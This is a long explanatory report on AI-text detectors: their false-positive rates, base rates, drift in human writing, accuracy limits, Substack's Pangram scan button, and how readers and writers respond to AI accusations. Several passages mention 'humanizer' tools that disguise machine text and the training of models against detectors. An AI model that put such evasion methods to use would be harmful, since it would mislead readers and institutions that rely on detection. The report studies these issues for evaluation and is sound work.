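| Jabarian and Imas, passages from before 2020 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, passages from before 2022 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, abstracts from 2009 to 2018 | 0.02% | | |
| Visokay and colleagues, web pages from before 2022 | 0.01% | | |
| Isley and colleagues, applicants from before ChatGPT | 0.3% | 0.8% | |

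The last row counts people, each of whom submitted at least five essays, so the rate per essay is lower. Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The larger tests set much tighter limits, with 1 error in 5,000 abstracts and 2 in 20,100 web pages. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a false positive rate of 1 in 25,000 for academic essays, while its competitor Turnitin reports 1 in 200 for itself. None of the independent tests is big enough to confirm Pangram's figure, but they make it believable.

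Jabarian and Imas also tested a RoBERTa detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It flagged 95% of their human passages at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Park's team appears to have used the same detector, so its 93% flag rate for the Wordvice documents probably has little to do with second-language writing.

Pangram's low false-positive rate comes partly from a cautious cut-off, which also lets some AI text through. It missed only 1% to 3% of the AI passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, and Epoch AI found that it caught all 297 passages that models had written from a short, plain prompt. When the models had five passages by a particular author to imitate, it missed 10%. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts, and the share Pangram missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. It also does worse on mathematics. *SnapJudge* (2026)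 found that Pangram 4 caught about 66% of passages with its cut-off set to allow one false positive in a thousand. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the newer Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of the paper's fully AI-written test documents and produced no false positives.

These rates also depend on using the detectors as their makers intend. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Isley and colleagues found that errors became much more common when they treated the "mixed" label, given to texts that seem partly human and partly AI, as a sign of AI use. For GPTZero, counting those labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised the false-positive rate per essay about tenfold.

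The free version of Pangram is far less reliable than the paid one. Visokay's team set it to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, and it then flagged 4.5% of old web pages in English and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Its errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates were causing them. In Pew's sample, however, the open model flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, so a rate measured on one collection of texts does not necessarily hold for another.

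Without software, people usually rely on a hunch, which is less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays. The officers found an essay that GPTZero had labelled as AI more suspicious than one it had labelled as human about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

At its default setting, a current commercial detector very rarely flags a text of a few hundred words that a person wrote before ChatGPT. But those writers had not spent years reading chatbot prose, and the false positive rate could be higher for people who have.

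### Flags on recent abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%.

These are flag rates rather than error rates, because nobody knows which of the recent authors used a chatbot and which only sounded like one.

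Tool use could account for all the flags. Karr's team had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, giving it only the abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones. At those detection rates, about a fifth of authors would need to have polished their abstracts with a chatbot to produce the 14.9%. Estimates that Nakajima and Mizuno cite put the share of AI-modified text at up to 22% in computer science papers by September 2024, and at 13.5% or more of biomedical abstracts that year. The flags are therefore about what one would expect if Pangram made no mistakes. It may still have made some, because these estimates are rough and are also based on wording.

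The differences between fields are harder to explain. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues found that scores tend to be higher for text with long words and academic vocabulary, and lower for text with numbers and symbols. But theologians presumably used long words in 2013 too, and Pangram flagged none of their abstracts from that year. Pangram also detects AI rewrites more easily in theology (92%) than in chemistry (74%), but the gap is still tenfold after adjusting for that. Either theologians use chatbots far more than chemists do, or something else about their writing has changed.

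In the Middlebury experiment, Pangram flagged 6.6% of the control group's text. That figure is closer to an error rate for people writing today, though it is an upper limit because some students may have broken the rules. It is also far higher than 1 in 5,000.

Whether a flag counts as a false accusation depends partly on the rules, since an author who asks a chatbot to smooth the English may be following the journal's policy. Disguised machine text, on the other hand, can escape detection. When Karr's team put the AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that disguises machine text, each detector flagged fewer than 4% of them. A different humanizer had little effect on Pangram in Jabarian and Imas's test, so how easily people can evade detection probably depends on the tool. With an effective humanizer, someone who sets out to cheat may be less likely to be flagged than someone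 who openly uses a chatbot to polish their own work.

### How much a flag proves

A teacher who has just seen a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. The false-positive rate alone can't settle that, because the answer also depends on the *base rate*, the share of AI-written texts among all those the teacher checks:

share of flags that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and f is its false-positive rate. Suppose a university checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 are AI-written and 900 are human-written, and the detector flags 95 of the AI-written ones.

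| False-positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | fewer than 1 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9 | 91% |
| 5% | 45 | 68% |
| 10% | 90 | 51% |

At 10%, a flag is about as informative as a coin toss. The best commercial detectors belong in the top row if their results on older writing still hold. The lower rows apply more to badly calibrated detectors, or to writers whose style is unusually close to a chatbot's.

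The base rate of AI writing matters just as much. Schnell considers a detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct, and if half are, 95% are correct. In the admissions programme that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025, so a flag there was probably correct. The same flag would be much weaker evidence in a seminar where hardly anyone cheats.

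A score such as "98% AI-generated" doesn't solve this problem. Schnell points out that, depending on the product, the number could be the share of sentences that look like AI, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a percentage. Even a calibrated probability assumes a base rate, which may not match the rate in the class in question.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a group with a much higher one. Suppose 90 of the 900 honest authors are heavy chatbot users who have absorbed its idioms, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them and nobody else. The overall rate is still 1%. If errors were independent, a student who submits 20 essays would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 1%, and an 88% chance at 10%. In practice, a student's essays share a style, so a detector that is wrong about one is more likely to be wrong about the next. A teacher who runs a second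 essay through the same detector to confirm the first result may therefore get the same error again.

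## What happens to a detector when human writing changes

Researchers test detectors, and companies train them, on text from before ChatGPT because a person almost certainly wrote it. But detectors have to judge new writing. *Drift*, a change over time in how people or models write, makes a detector's training examples out of date.

Developers can deal with drift in models by generating fresh examples with each new model. They have no such source of new human text, because a chatbot may have written part of any essay from 2026. Isley and colleagues could measure GPTZero's error rate only on applications from before ChatGPT, and assumed it stayed low afterwards. Their main finding hardly depends on this assumption, because the share of applicants with a flagged essay rose from almost none to 56% in three years, and unaided writing is very unlikely to change that fast. But changes in human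 writing could account for a few of those percentage points without anyone being able to tell.

Recent text with verified authorship is scarce. *Frontier models need only one text* tested five detectors on 1,000 American news articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, but had no independent record of who wrote them. It used the verdicts of Pangram 4.1 (188 AI, 812 human) as the answer key. If Pangram wrongly flagged an article by a reporter who writes like a chatbot, the test would count the same mistake by another detector as correct.

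### Pretending that chatbots arrived in 2010

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, got round the shortage by setting the problem in the past. They imagined that chatbots had become widespread after 2010, so a developer could trust only text from 2010 or earlier to be human. They could then test the resulting detectors on abstracts from as late as 2020, which people had in fact written.

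Ren's team sampled 10,000 arXiv abstracts from every second year between 2010 and 2020. Four recent language models produced machine versions by summarising an abstract, writing a new one from the summary and checking the grammar. The team trained a classifier on machine-written abstracts and on human abstracts from 2010, then had it judge single sentences from each later year in the sample.

They also tested a popular method for estimating how much of a collection is machine-written, developed by Weixin Liang's group, which also ran the TOEFL experiment. The method compares word frequencies in known human and known machine text, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the collection. It estimated that 2.3% of the sentences in human abstracts from 2010 were machine-written, and 15.1% of those in human abstracts from 2020, when the true share was practically zero.

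The classifier wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. Its performance declined gradually, and both methods' errors grew by an average of about 1.3 percentage points a year over the decade.

A detector can fail this way even if it was perfect on its training data, because many rules can separate the same two sets of examples. Suppose that authors in 2010 usually wrote "in this paper" while chatbots wrote "this work", and that chatbots' sentences had a more even rhythm. A detector could learn to rely on either difference. If authors later start writing "this work", a detector that relies on the phrase will flag them, but one that relies on rhythm will not.

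Here, newer human writing looked more like a chatbot's, though in principle it could have looked less like one. This may be because today's models learned from a great deal of text written in the 2010s. Some of the drift probably also reflects the growing share of computer science papers on arXiv rather than a change in style.

These error rates are weak evidence about commercial detectors, which judge longer texts, are trained on far more examples and use a more cautious cut-off. Ren's team trained models on data from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Their ordinary classifiers estimated a rise in chatbot use more than three times as large as the estimate from a method designed to cope with drift. Pangram's estimate was close to the lower figure, so a large, professionally trained detector may have kept up with drift so far.

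Many studies of chatbot use in science rely on the method from Liang's group, and their estimates may be too high if their examples of human writing are old. Pangram flagged 14.9% of recent abstracts for Karr and colleagues. Chatbot use could account for all of those flags if the published estimates are right, but more of the flags could be mistakes if changes in human writing have inflated the estimates.

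### Learning from the texts being tested

The method that coped with drift is a form of *test-time adaptation*, in which a detector goes on learning from the texts it has to judge. Nobody needs to know which of these are human. For the 2020 abstracts, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Collect text that is certainly machine-written, by having language models rewrite abstracts from 2020.
2. Add a batch of unlabelled 2020 abstracts, some human and some machine-written.
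3. Estimate what share of the batch is machine-written, from how many of its sentences score as high as the known machine text.
4. Set aside that share of the batch, starting with the highest scores, and treat the rest as human for the time being.
5. Train the classifier again on these provisional labels, and repeat from step 3.

The method works because models produce fairly uniform text, which stands out in a large batch even when single sentences are hard to judge. A second version also used the human abstracts from 2010. The table shows the share of human sentences that each detector classified as human.

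| Detector | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, human examples from 2010 | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| Adapted to the batch | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Adapted to the batch, with human examples from 2010 | 91.1% | 85.9% |

The first adapted version barely changed over the decade, but it was worse than the ordinary classifier at catching machine-written text. Ren and colleagues suspect that a detector needs some labelled human writing to do both jobs well. The method also needs a batch of texts, which a journal with thousands of submissions has but a teacher with a single suspicious essay does not. In the experiment, half of each batch was machine-written, a much higher share than many classes would have.

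A bigger limitation for studying uptake is that nobody in 2020 had spent years reading chatbot prose. The simulation measures ordinary change in scientific English, which the method can handle because human and machine text remain different. If people start to write like chatbots, their sentences will score as high as the known machine text, and step 4 will set them aside as machine-written.

### The most that any detector can achieve

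Ren's team gives a limit that applies to every detector, however it learns:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of human texts that a detector labels human and the share of machine texts that it labels machine-written. TV is the *total variation distance* between human and machine writing. Any set of texts, such as all essays that contain "delve", includes some share of all machine-written essays and some share of all human essays. TV is the largest difference between these two shares for any set. It is 0 if people and chatbots write exactly alike, and 1 if no text could come from both.

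The proof is short. The texts that a detector calls human form a set like any other. If that set contains a share H of human texts and a share G of machine texts, then

balanced accuracy = ½ × H + ½ × (1 − G) = ½ + ½ × (H − G)

and H − G cannot be larger than TV. With a TV of 0.98, the best possible balanced accuracy is 1.98 / 2, or 99%. With a TV of 0.5 it is 75%. This is the same limit as Schnell's smallest possible error, because TV equals 1 minus the overlap between the two kinds of writing.

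By the same argument, the share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, so allowing fewer false positives lowers the limit on how many machine texts it can catch. If TV is 0.5 and the developers allow 1% false positives, that limit is 51%.

Suppose a share λ of human texts became indistinguishable from chatbot text, while the rest stayed the same. TV would shrink to (1 − λ) times its old value. If it started at 0.98 and 10% of human texts changed, it would fall to 0.88, and the best possible accuracy would fall from 99% to 94%. About half of human texts would have to change to bring TV down to 0.5.

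The average doesn't show what happens to the people whose writing changed. If their prose had become statistically identical to a chatbot's, any detector would flag it as often as it flags chatbot text, so one that catches 95% of machine writing would flag 95% of theirs. No real group is likely to have changed that much, but heavy chatbot users could have changed partly in that direction.

Detectors now seem to be limited more by their training examples than by overlap between human and machine writing. Ren's team could tell the two apart almost perfectly, even from a single sentence, when the training and test texts were of the same kind. But the human texts in those tests dated from 2020, so the result doesn't show whether the writing of today's heavy chatbot users is as easy to tell from machine text.

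### Are the measured changes large enough to matter?

The podcast studies provide the best measurements of uptake, and the changes they found are tiny for a detector's purposes. Anderson and colleagues measured 4.30 uses of "delve" per million words in recent podcasts. At that rate, about one 1,000-word text in 230 would contain the word, compared with one in 340 at the old rate.

Even for a crude detector that flagged every 1,000-word text containing "delve", the false-positive rate would rise only from 0.29% to 0.43%. Real detectors weigh many features, so one word would rarely decide the result, and the newest chatbots no longer overuse "delve".

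The other marker words do not add much. Together, all 20 in the Florida podcasts rose from 214 to 223 uses per million words, or one extra marker word in about 108 texts of 1,000 words. Counting only the 14 words that became more common gives one extra word in 40 texts. These words are more common in formal writing than in speech, so the effect on essays could be a few times larger, but it would still be small.

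Sentence patterns, tone and structure could matter much more, because they are present in every paragraph. Karr's team found moderate correlations, of 0.30 to 0.35, between detector scores and the use of long or academic words. About 18% of the words in these texts had at least ten letters, or 180 per 1,000 words, so a habit of choosing slightly longer words would change a text of that length in dozens of places. But the correlations mix human originals with machine rewrites, so they don't show how much longer words raise the score of unaided human writing.

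Features like these have been changing quickly in published science. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed 638,937 preprint abstracts, dated up to April 2026. For each feature, they fitted this line to the monthly averages:

y = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × I + β₃ × T

t is the number of months from the start, I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and T is the number of months since November 2022. β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend after ChatGPT's release. The table shows β₃ as a yearly figure, divided by the feature's standard deviation before the release.

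| Feature | AI | Quantitative biology | Statistics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables per word | +4.15 | +3.78 | +2.75 | +1.24 |
| Lists of three | +2.69 | +1.14 | +1.60 | +0.55 |
| Em dashes | +2.35 | +1.45 | +1.46 | +2.84 |
| Depth of the most complex sentence | −2.13 | −1.31 | −1.69 | −1.88 |

All sixteen changes are statistically significant. Compared with the earlier trend, words grew longer in every field and sentences grew less deep, meaning they had fewer layers of phrases and clauses hanging from one another. The change in the AI abstracts was about half an American school grade a year on one standard readability formula, mostly because of longer words.

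If a detector had learned human writing from 2015 abstracts, many of today's abstracts would differ from its examples in these respects. But Hubarava and Ineichen count all abstracts, including those that chatbots wrote or edited, and do not attribute the changes to any cause. Chatbots could account for nearly all of the change. If even a small part came from people writing unaided, that part would affect a detector more than the rise of "delve" would.

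The known uptake of chatbot style in human writing is too small to trigger a detector. Uptake of these features might trigger one, but nobody has measured them in prose that recent authors certainly wrote alone.

### New models also write differently

Changes in AI writing mostly make detectors miss AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors on rewrites by their 23 models, which date from June 2023 to August 2026. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites by the model it was trained on.

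Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually worked on its next one, catching more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor in the study. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabularies differed most from those of their nearest predecessors. Across all pairs of models, the more two vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one model did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85).

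*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise found that detectors trained on essays by one GPT model often worked on essays by several related models. So when a new model is released, a detector may work as well as before, or it may suddenly fail.

Commercial detectors have this problem too. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren's team had it rewrite 100 abstracts, and Pangram detected AI involvement in only 34% of the rewrites. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren's team suggests the difference may come from the length of the texts, or from prompts and material unlike those Pangram had trained on. A new version of Pangram did much better in May.

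Updating detection to catch new models can cause more human writing to be wrongly flagged. Nakajima and Mizuno also ran all 23 of their detectors together and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, because each extra detector added its own mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting a stricter common cut-off for the 23 detectors brought false positives down to about the same level and missed a sixth of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

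Developers can't stop covering the old models either, since text by them is still in circulation. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors for the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Such a detector would probably also not flag a person who picked up "delve" and "intricate" in 2023. A detector that still covers GPT-4 is more likely to flag that person, for habits that the latest chatbots have dropped.

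### How to find out whether uptake causes false positives

A direct test needs recent prose that people certainly wrote without help. Researchers would recruit heavy chatbot users and people who hardly use chatbots, and have both groups write several hundred words on the same subjects in a supervised room with no chatbot. They would then run the texts through the current versions of Pangram, GPTZero and other detectors, and compare the false-positive rates for the two groups.

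Each writer should also supply an essay written before ChatGPT, because heavy users may always have written differently. If the detectors score heavy users' new prose as more AI-like than their old prose, and the gap is much smaller for the other group, heavy users have probably picked up the style from chatbots. If both groups' scores have risen equally, the cause could be ordinary change in how people write, or chatbot idioms that people pick up second-hand.

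Detector scores would be more useful than flags alone, since a score can rise a long way before it crosses the cut-off. Flags are so rare that a small study could easily miss a real difference. If a detector's true flag rates were 1% for heavy users' texts and 0.1% for others', a study would need about 1,100 texts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The 205 unaided Middlebury essays are a useful start, but even if a detector flagged none of them, its true flag rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

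Writing in a supervised room is hastier and less polished than most coursework, so the absolute rates might not apply to essays that students write at home. This would affect the comparison between groups less. People who don't use chatbots will be hard to find, at least among students, and even they read emails and articles written by chatbots.

Ren's team knows of no way to get verified recent prose except paying people to write it, and notes that paid writing will differ from other prose. Training a detector this way would be very expensive, since Pangram's classifier learned from millions of texts. A test needs far fewer texts, and paying two groups of 1,100 writers 50 dollars a person would cost 110,000 dollars.

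## Substack's scan button and accusations between readers and writers

On 21 July 2026 Substack, a platform for free and paid newsletters, gave its readers a button that checks a text for AI writing. The button runs Pangram, which did best in most of the tests of commercial detectors described earlier. Teachers and editors had used such software for years, but now any reader could use it on a stranger's post. People soon disagreed about what the results prove.

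### What the reader and the writer see

Readers can choose "scan for AI text" from a menu at the top of each Substack post to see a percentage (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*). According to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026), the scan also works on comments, replies and notes (the short posts in Substack's feed), as long as the text has more than 100 words and appeared after the launch. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* reports that only the reader who runs the scan sees the result, though that reader can post a screenshot.

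Writers can run their drafts through Pangram before publishing and add a statement called "How I make this", which explains whether and how they use AI. They can also switch detection off for a post, or report and remove a scan they think is wrong. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, a company spokesperson says that the tools don't affect which posts people discover on the platform.

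Two days before the launch, deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, showed that Pangram's result can depend on how much of a text is pasted in. Someone had accused him of using AI, citing a passage of about 300 words from a year-old essay. Pangram labeled the passage 100% AI with high confidence, and deBoer got the same result when he tried it. When he pasted in the whole essay, about 5,000 words, Pangram labeled it 100% human, also with high confidence. It also labeled the passage human when he split it into smaller pieces. He says that no language model has written or edited anything he publishes.

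A 5,000-word essay contains about 17 passages of 300 words, so an accuser who looks for the one that sounds most like a chatbot has many more chances of finding a false positive than someone who scans the whole essay once.

Readers can also misunderstand the percentage. It is supposed to be the share of the text that AI wrote, but deBoer notes that many people take "100% AI" to mean that Pangram is certain. Even that share can be inaccurate. The newsletter Tech Trenches cites an explanation that Pangram's co-founder and chief executive, Max Spero, posted the day before the launch. Version 3.3 divided a text into segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and gave one verdict on each. If a chatbot had written 50 words of a 200-word segment, the whole segment could count as AI. Spero said this was not ideal and that changes were coming. If a 900-word post fell into three equal segments and one contained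 75 machine-written words, the reader would presumably see 33%, when the true share is about 8%.

### Why the company wanted it

Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, uses the word "Claudefishing" for cases where a reader admires a post for its human voice and then finds out that a chatbot wrote it. He objects to the mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, not to AI as such, and says that Substack itself uses AI to write software and do research. He argues that readers who have to wonder about every post will trust writers less, which also hurts writers who use AI with care.

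In Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), Spero asks why he should read a newsletter that its author couldn't be bothered to write. His objection is to the lack of effort, so it would apply even to a chatbot's newsletter that was accurate and well phrased.

Some writers were pleased with the scan button, according to *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community* (Weinreich, 2026). Sam Kriss, who writes a popular newsletter on culture and politics, said platforms will survive only if they can guarantee that a person wrote what people are reading. Sarah Fay, who teaches creative writing at Northwestern University, argued that people who leave the editing to AI give up the part of the work that creates a writer's voice. She sees nothing wrong with using AI, but wants writers to be open about it.

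Both companies also have money at stake, since Substack wants subscribers to pay for human writing and Pangram sells AI detection. Shortly before the launch, Pangram scanned just over a million social media posts and flagged 21.9% of those on Substack as AI-generated or AI-assisted, compared with more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. Substack had the lowest share of any platform in the study, an advantage Best had reason to protect.

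### What writers object to

The most common fear is a false accusation. Sam Illingworth, a professor in Scotland who writes a newsletter about using AI critically, says that the scan button makes writers "guilty until proven human", and that a wrong flag could cost them paying subscribers. Spero told 404 Media that Pangram wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. At that rate, scanning a million human-written posts would produce about 100 false flags. The rate among the posts readers choose to scan could be higher, because they are more likely to scan posts that sound like a chatbot, and Pangram is presumably more likely to wrongly flag those posts too.

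Illingworth also says that Pangram looks for predictable, structured phrasing and is therefore biased against neurodivergent writers and people who learned English as a second language. That description fits older detectors based on token statistics better than it fits Pangram, and the 2023 experiment with TOEFL essays did not include Pangram. Tech Trenches mentions a June 2026 test from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in which Pangram flagged none of 40 academic papers by second-language writers. But zero errors in 40 papers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, and each paper had at least 4,000 words. A 150-word comment gives the detector much less text to analyze, and nobody seems to have run the same test on short posts.

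In *I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI*, Lizabeth (2026), whose native language has no articles or phrasal verbs, describes writing a post in a notes app somewhere with hardly any internet connection, only for the scan to call it AI-generated. Lizabeth cut and shortened sentences, then turned detection off when the post still scored 67% AI. Months later the same text scanned as 100% human, possibly because Pangram had moved from version 3.3 to 4.1 by November. If the account is accurate, the correction came long after most readers had seen the post.

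Other critics use AI themselves and object that a percentage can't describe how they use it. Illingworth asks what share of a text is AI if he has an idea himself and then talks it over with a chatbot. Monica Herbet, in a comment quoted by McPhee, says that she uses AI but brings her own memories, opinions and final judgement, and that "the presence of AI does not prove the absence of a human". Substack partly concedes the point, saying that the tool can detect whether AI shaped the words but not whether anyone took care over them.

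Tech Trenches blames Substack's incentives. Substack had told new writers that those who posted at least three notes in their launch week gained 50% more subscribers than those who didn't. Tech Trenches argues that the company encouraged people to post often and now lets readers inspect the writers, but has left the feed unchanged. The piece also cites Karen Spinner's count across about 16,800 posts in 31 categories. One sentence pattern that chatbots overuse was about five times as common as before ChatGPT, and newsletters launched after late 2022 used it more than twice as often as older ones. New writers who want to grow quickly may rely on chatbots more, or may have learned to write by reading chatbot-like posts. Spinner's count can't distinguish between these explanations, as she acknowledges.

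### Disputes, and what has happened since

A writer who disputes a scan can remove it without proving anything to Substack. Removal is quick, but it doesn't persuade a reader who has already seen the number, and no person looks at the evidence. Spero has compared the false positives with those of airport scanners, and Tech Trenches replies that at an airport somebody opens the bag before anything happens to the traveller. The feature doesn't include remedies that might persuade a sceptical reader, such as a record of the drafts.

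Turning detection off also has a drawback, because readers then see the words "AI detection unavailable". If most writers with clean results leave the scan on, since it does them no harm, readers will reasonably guess that those who turned it off had something to hide. They will be wrong about people like Lizabeth. Hybrid Horizons' *The Wrong Seam* argues that a percentage, which readers can get in one tap, looks like a measurement, while a writer's "How I make this" statement takes time to read and looks like a defence.

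In August, Best told Weinreich that he expects new norms to develop, and that readers will be perfectly happy with heavily AI-assisted writing in some cases. Substack does not seem to have published how often readers use the button or how many scans writers have removed, and there is no public evidence that the share of AI text on the platform has fallen. The developer Perry Metzger argues that any fall would be temporary, because people can train a model against any detector until its text gets through. Mor Naaman, a researcher, expects writers to scan their drafts first and rewrite whatever gets flagged, which will sometimes include sentences they wrote themselves.

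### Writers who change their style

Such suspicion is common well beyond Substack. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the experience of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter for more than 20 years. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged a writing sample that McGraw says she wrote herself. The client hired someone else and told NPR the reasons were experience and fit.

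McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, including the em dash, which she learned to use in journalism school. She sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. Jenny Campbell, the Reddit user who puts deliberate mistakes in her posts, gave WHYY a similar account. Both women now avoid chatbot idioms that they had used for years before chatbots existed.

This probably does little against a good detector, which weighs patterns across the whole text, as Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR. It may work better on human readers, who look for the few well-known signs they remember.

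Avoiding chatbot-like writing changes a person's style, just as picking it up does. A researcher who compared McGraw's prose from before and after the accusation to look for chatbot influence would find a real change, but the later prose would be less like a chatbot's.

### How well readers judge

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports the experiment described earlier, in which only those of the nine readers who often wrote with chatbots could reliably spot AI text. In the full study, people read 300 non-fiction articles, labelled each as human or AI-written and explained why in a paragraph. The majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong about only one article, which beat most of the detectors tested. These readers had no special training or feedback. They relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed subtler features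 that are hard for software to assess.

An accuser online usually acts alone, and one reader is less accurate than a majority of five. Frequent users were right 92.7% of the time on average. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be wrong about 0.35% of the time, or once in 300 articles, which matches the observed result. The table applies the frequent users' 92.7% and the other readers' 56.7% to 1,000 posts, of which 200 are AI-written, roughly the share Pangram reports for Substack. It assumes that readers are equally accurate on human and AI text.

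| Who judges | AI posts spotted, of 200 | People wrongly accused, of 800 | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader who rarely writes with chatbots | 113 | 346 | 25% |
| One frequent user | 185 | 58 | 76% |
| Majority of five frequent users | 199 | 3 | 99% |

So when a casual reader says that a post "sounds like ChatGPT", the accusation is more likely wrong than right, and even a practised reader would wrongly accuse many people. Accusers do somewhat better if they speak up only when they are sure.

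Untrained judgement was also poor in other tests. The admissions officers described earlier did only somewhat better than guessing. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), readers saw a set of news snippets and were asked which one came from AI. They were wrong more often than right, and they picked the human-written snippet more often than any other.

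The AI-written articles in Russell's study came from three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Current chatbots have largely stopped using the words those models overused, so a reader who had learned only those words would do worse today. Frequent users probably keep up because they read new models' prose as it appears.

The people best at recognising chatbot idioms are therefore the people most exposed to them, and so the most likely to have had the chance to absorb them. A heavy user who has absorbed some may sound normal to casual readers but like a machine to other heavy users. Nobody seems to have tested whether skilled readers can tell a chatbot's text from unaided prose by someone who has picked up its habits. This test could be added to the supervised writing study proposed for detectors, since both could use the same texts.

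### What suspicion does to trust

People trust a text a little less when they are told it comes from AI, even if the text is the same. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites several experiments with this result and repeats the test with a high-quality survey sample. Respondents read an article about a major public policy proposal, with or without an AI label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had only limited effects on their other reactions.

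Suspicion does more damage when it falls on a person. Tech Trenches describes a preregistered experiment by Haoran Chu and colleagues, who showed 644 people in the United States fictional college applications and recorded which applicants they suspected of using AI. Participants suspected international students more often, especially when the writing had features that sound machine-made. When they thought a text came from AI, they rated the applicant as less competent, less sociable, less moral and less likely to succeed.

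Participants formed these suspicions themselves, so some may have disliked an application first and then decided that a chatbot wrote it, which would exaggerate the effect of suspicion on their ratings. The first result is still troubling. The same idioms raised more suspicion when readers thought the author was foreign, so readers can be unfair to second-language writers even where the software isn't. A scan that returns "100% human" could clear a writer whom readers wrongly suspect, but a false flag would confirm what they already believed.

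Readers in one experiment also judged a policy article whose author they did not care about, while those in the other judged a college application, which is about the applicant. Most of Substack is closer to the application, because people subscribe to a particular writer.

### Fears about the web and what researchers measured

People's beliefs about AI text may be more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and ran Pangram on them. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew found a similar share among dated pages using a different method. The team then tested whether common fears about the spread of AI text were true.

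According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, a study of web pages from August 2022 to May 2025 supported two of six hypotheses. As the share of AI text rose, pages became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that facts had become less accurate or styles less varied. But most American adults in their survey believed that AI text had all four effects.

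The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. AI text rose steadily over the 33 months, so anything else that changed steadily would correlate with it, and the two confirmed effects may have other causes. The public could also still be right about style, since failing to find an effect does not rule one out. Sourati and colleagues did find that texts had become more uniform in complexity, though in three particular collections and with a different measure.

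People who rarely or never use AI believed in AI's harms to the web more than frequent users did. In Russell's test, such people could barely tell AI text from human text. If those who believe AI is harmful are also more likely to accuse writers of using it, many accusations will come from the readers least able to judge. Frequent users have their own bias, since people who like a tool have reason to think it harmless.

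### When a good letter stops meaning anything

Readers also care about a text's origin because writing used to take effort. The economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling explains why that effort was useful. Suppose a tailored job application raises a programmer's expected earnings by 3 dollars, and writing it takes 2 dollars' worth of a strong programmer's time but 4 dollars' worth of a weak one's. Only the strong programmer will bother, so an employer can learn something from the application even if its content is useless. If a chatbot can write it for a few cents, both programmers will send one and the employer will learn nothing.

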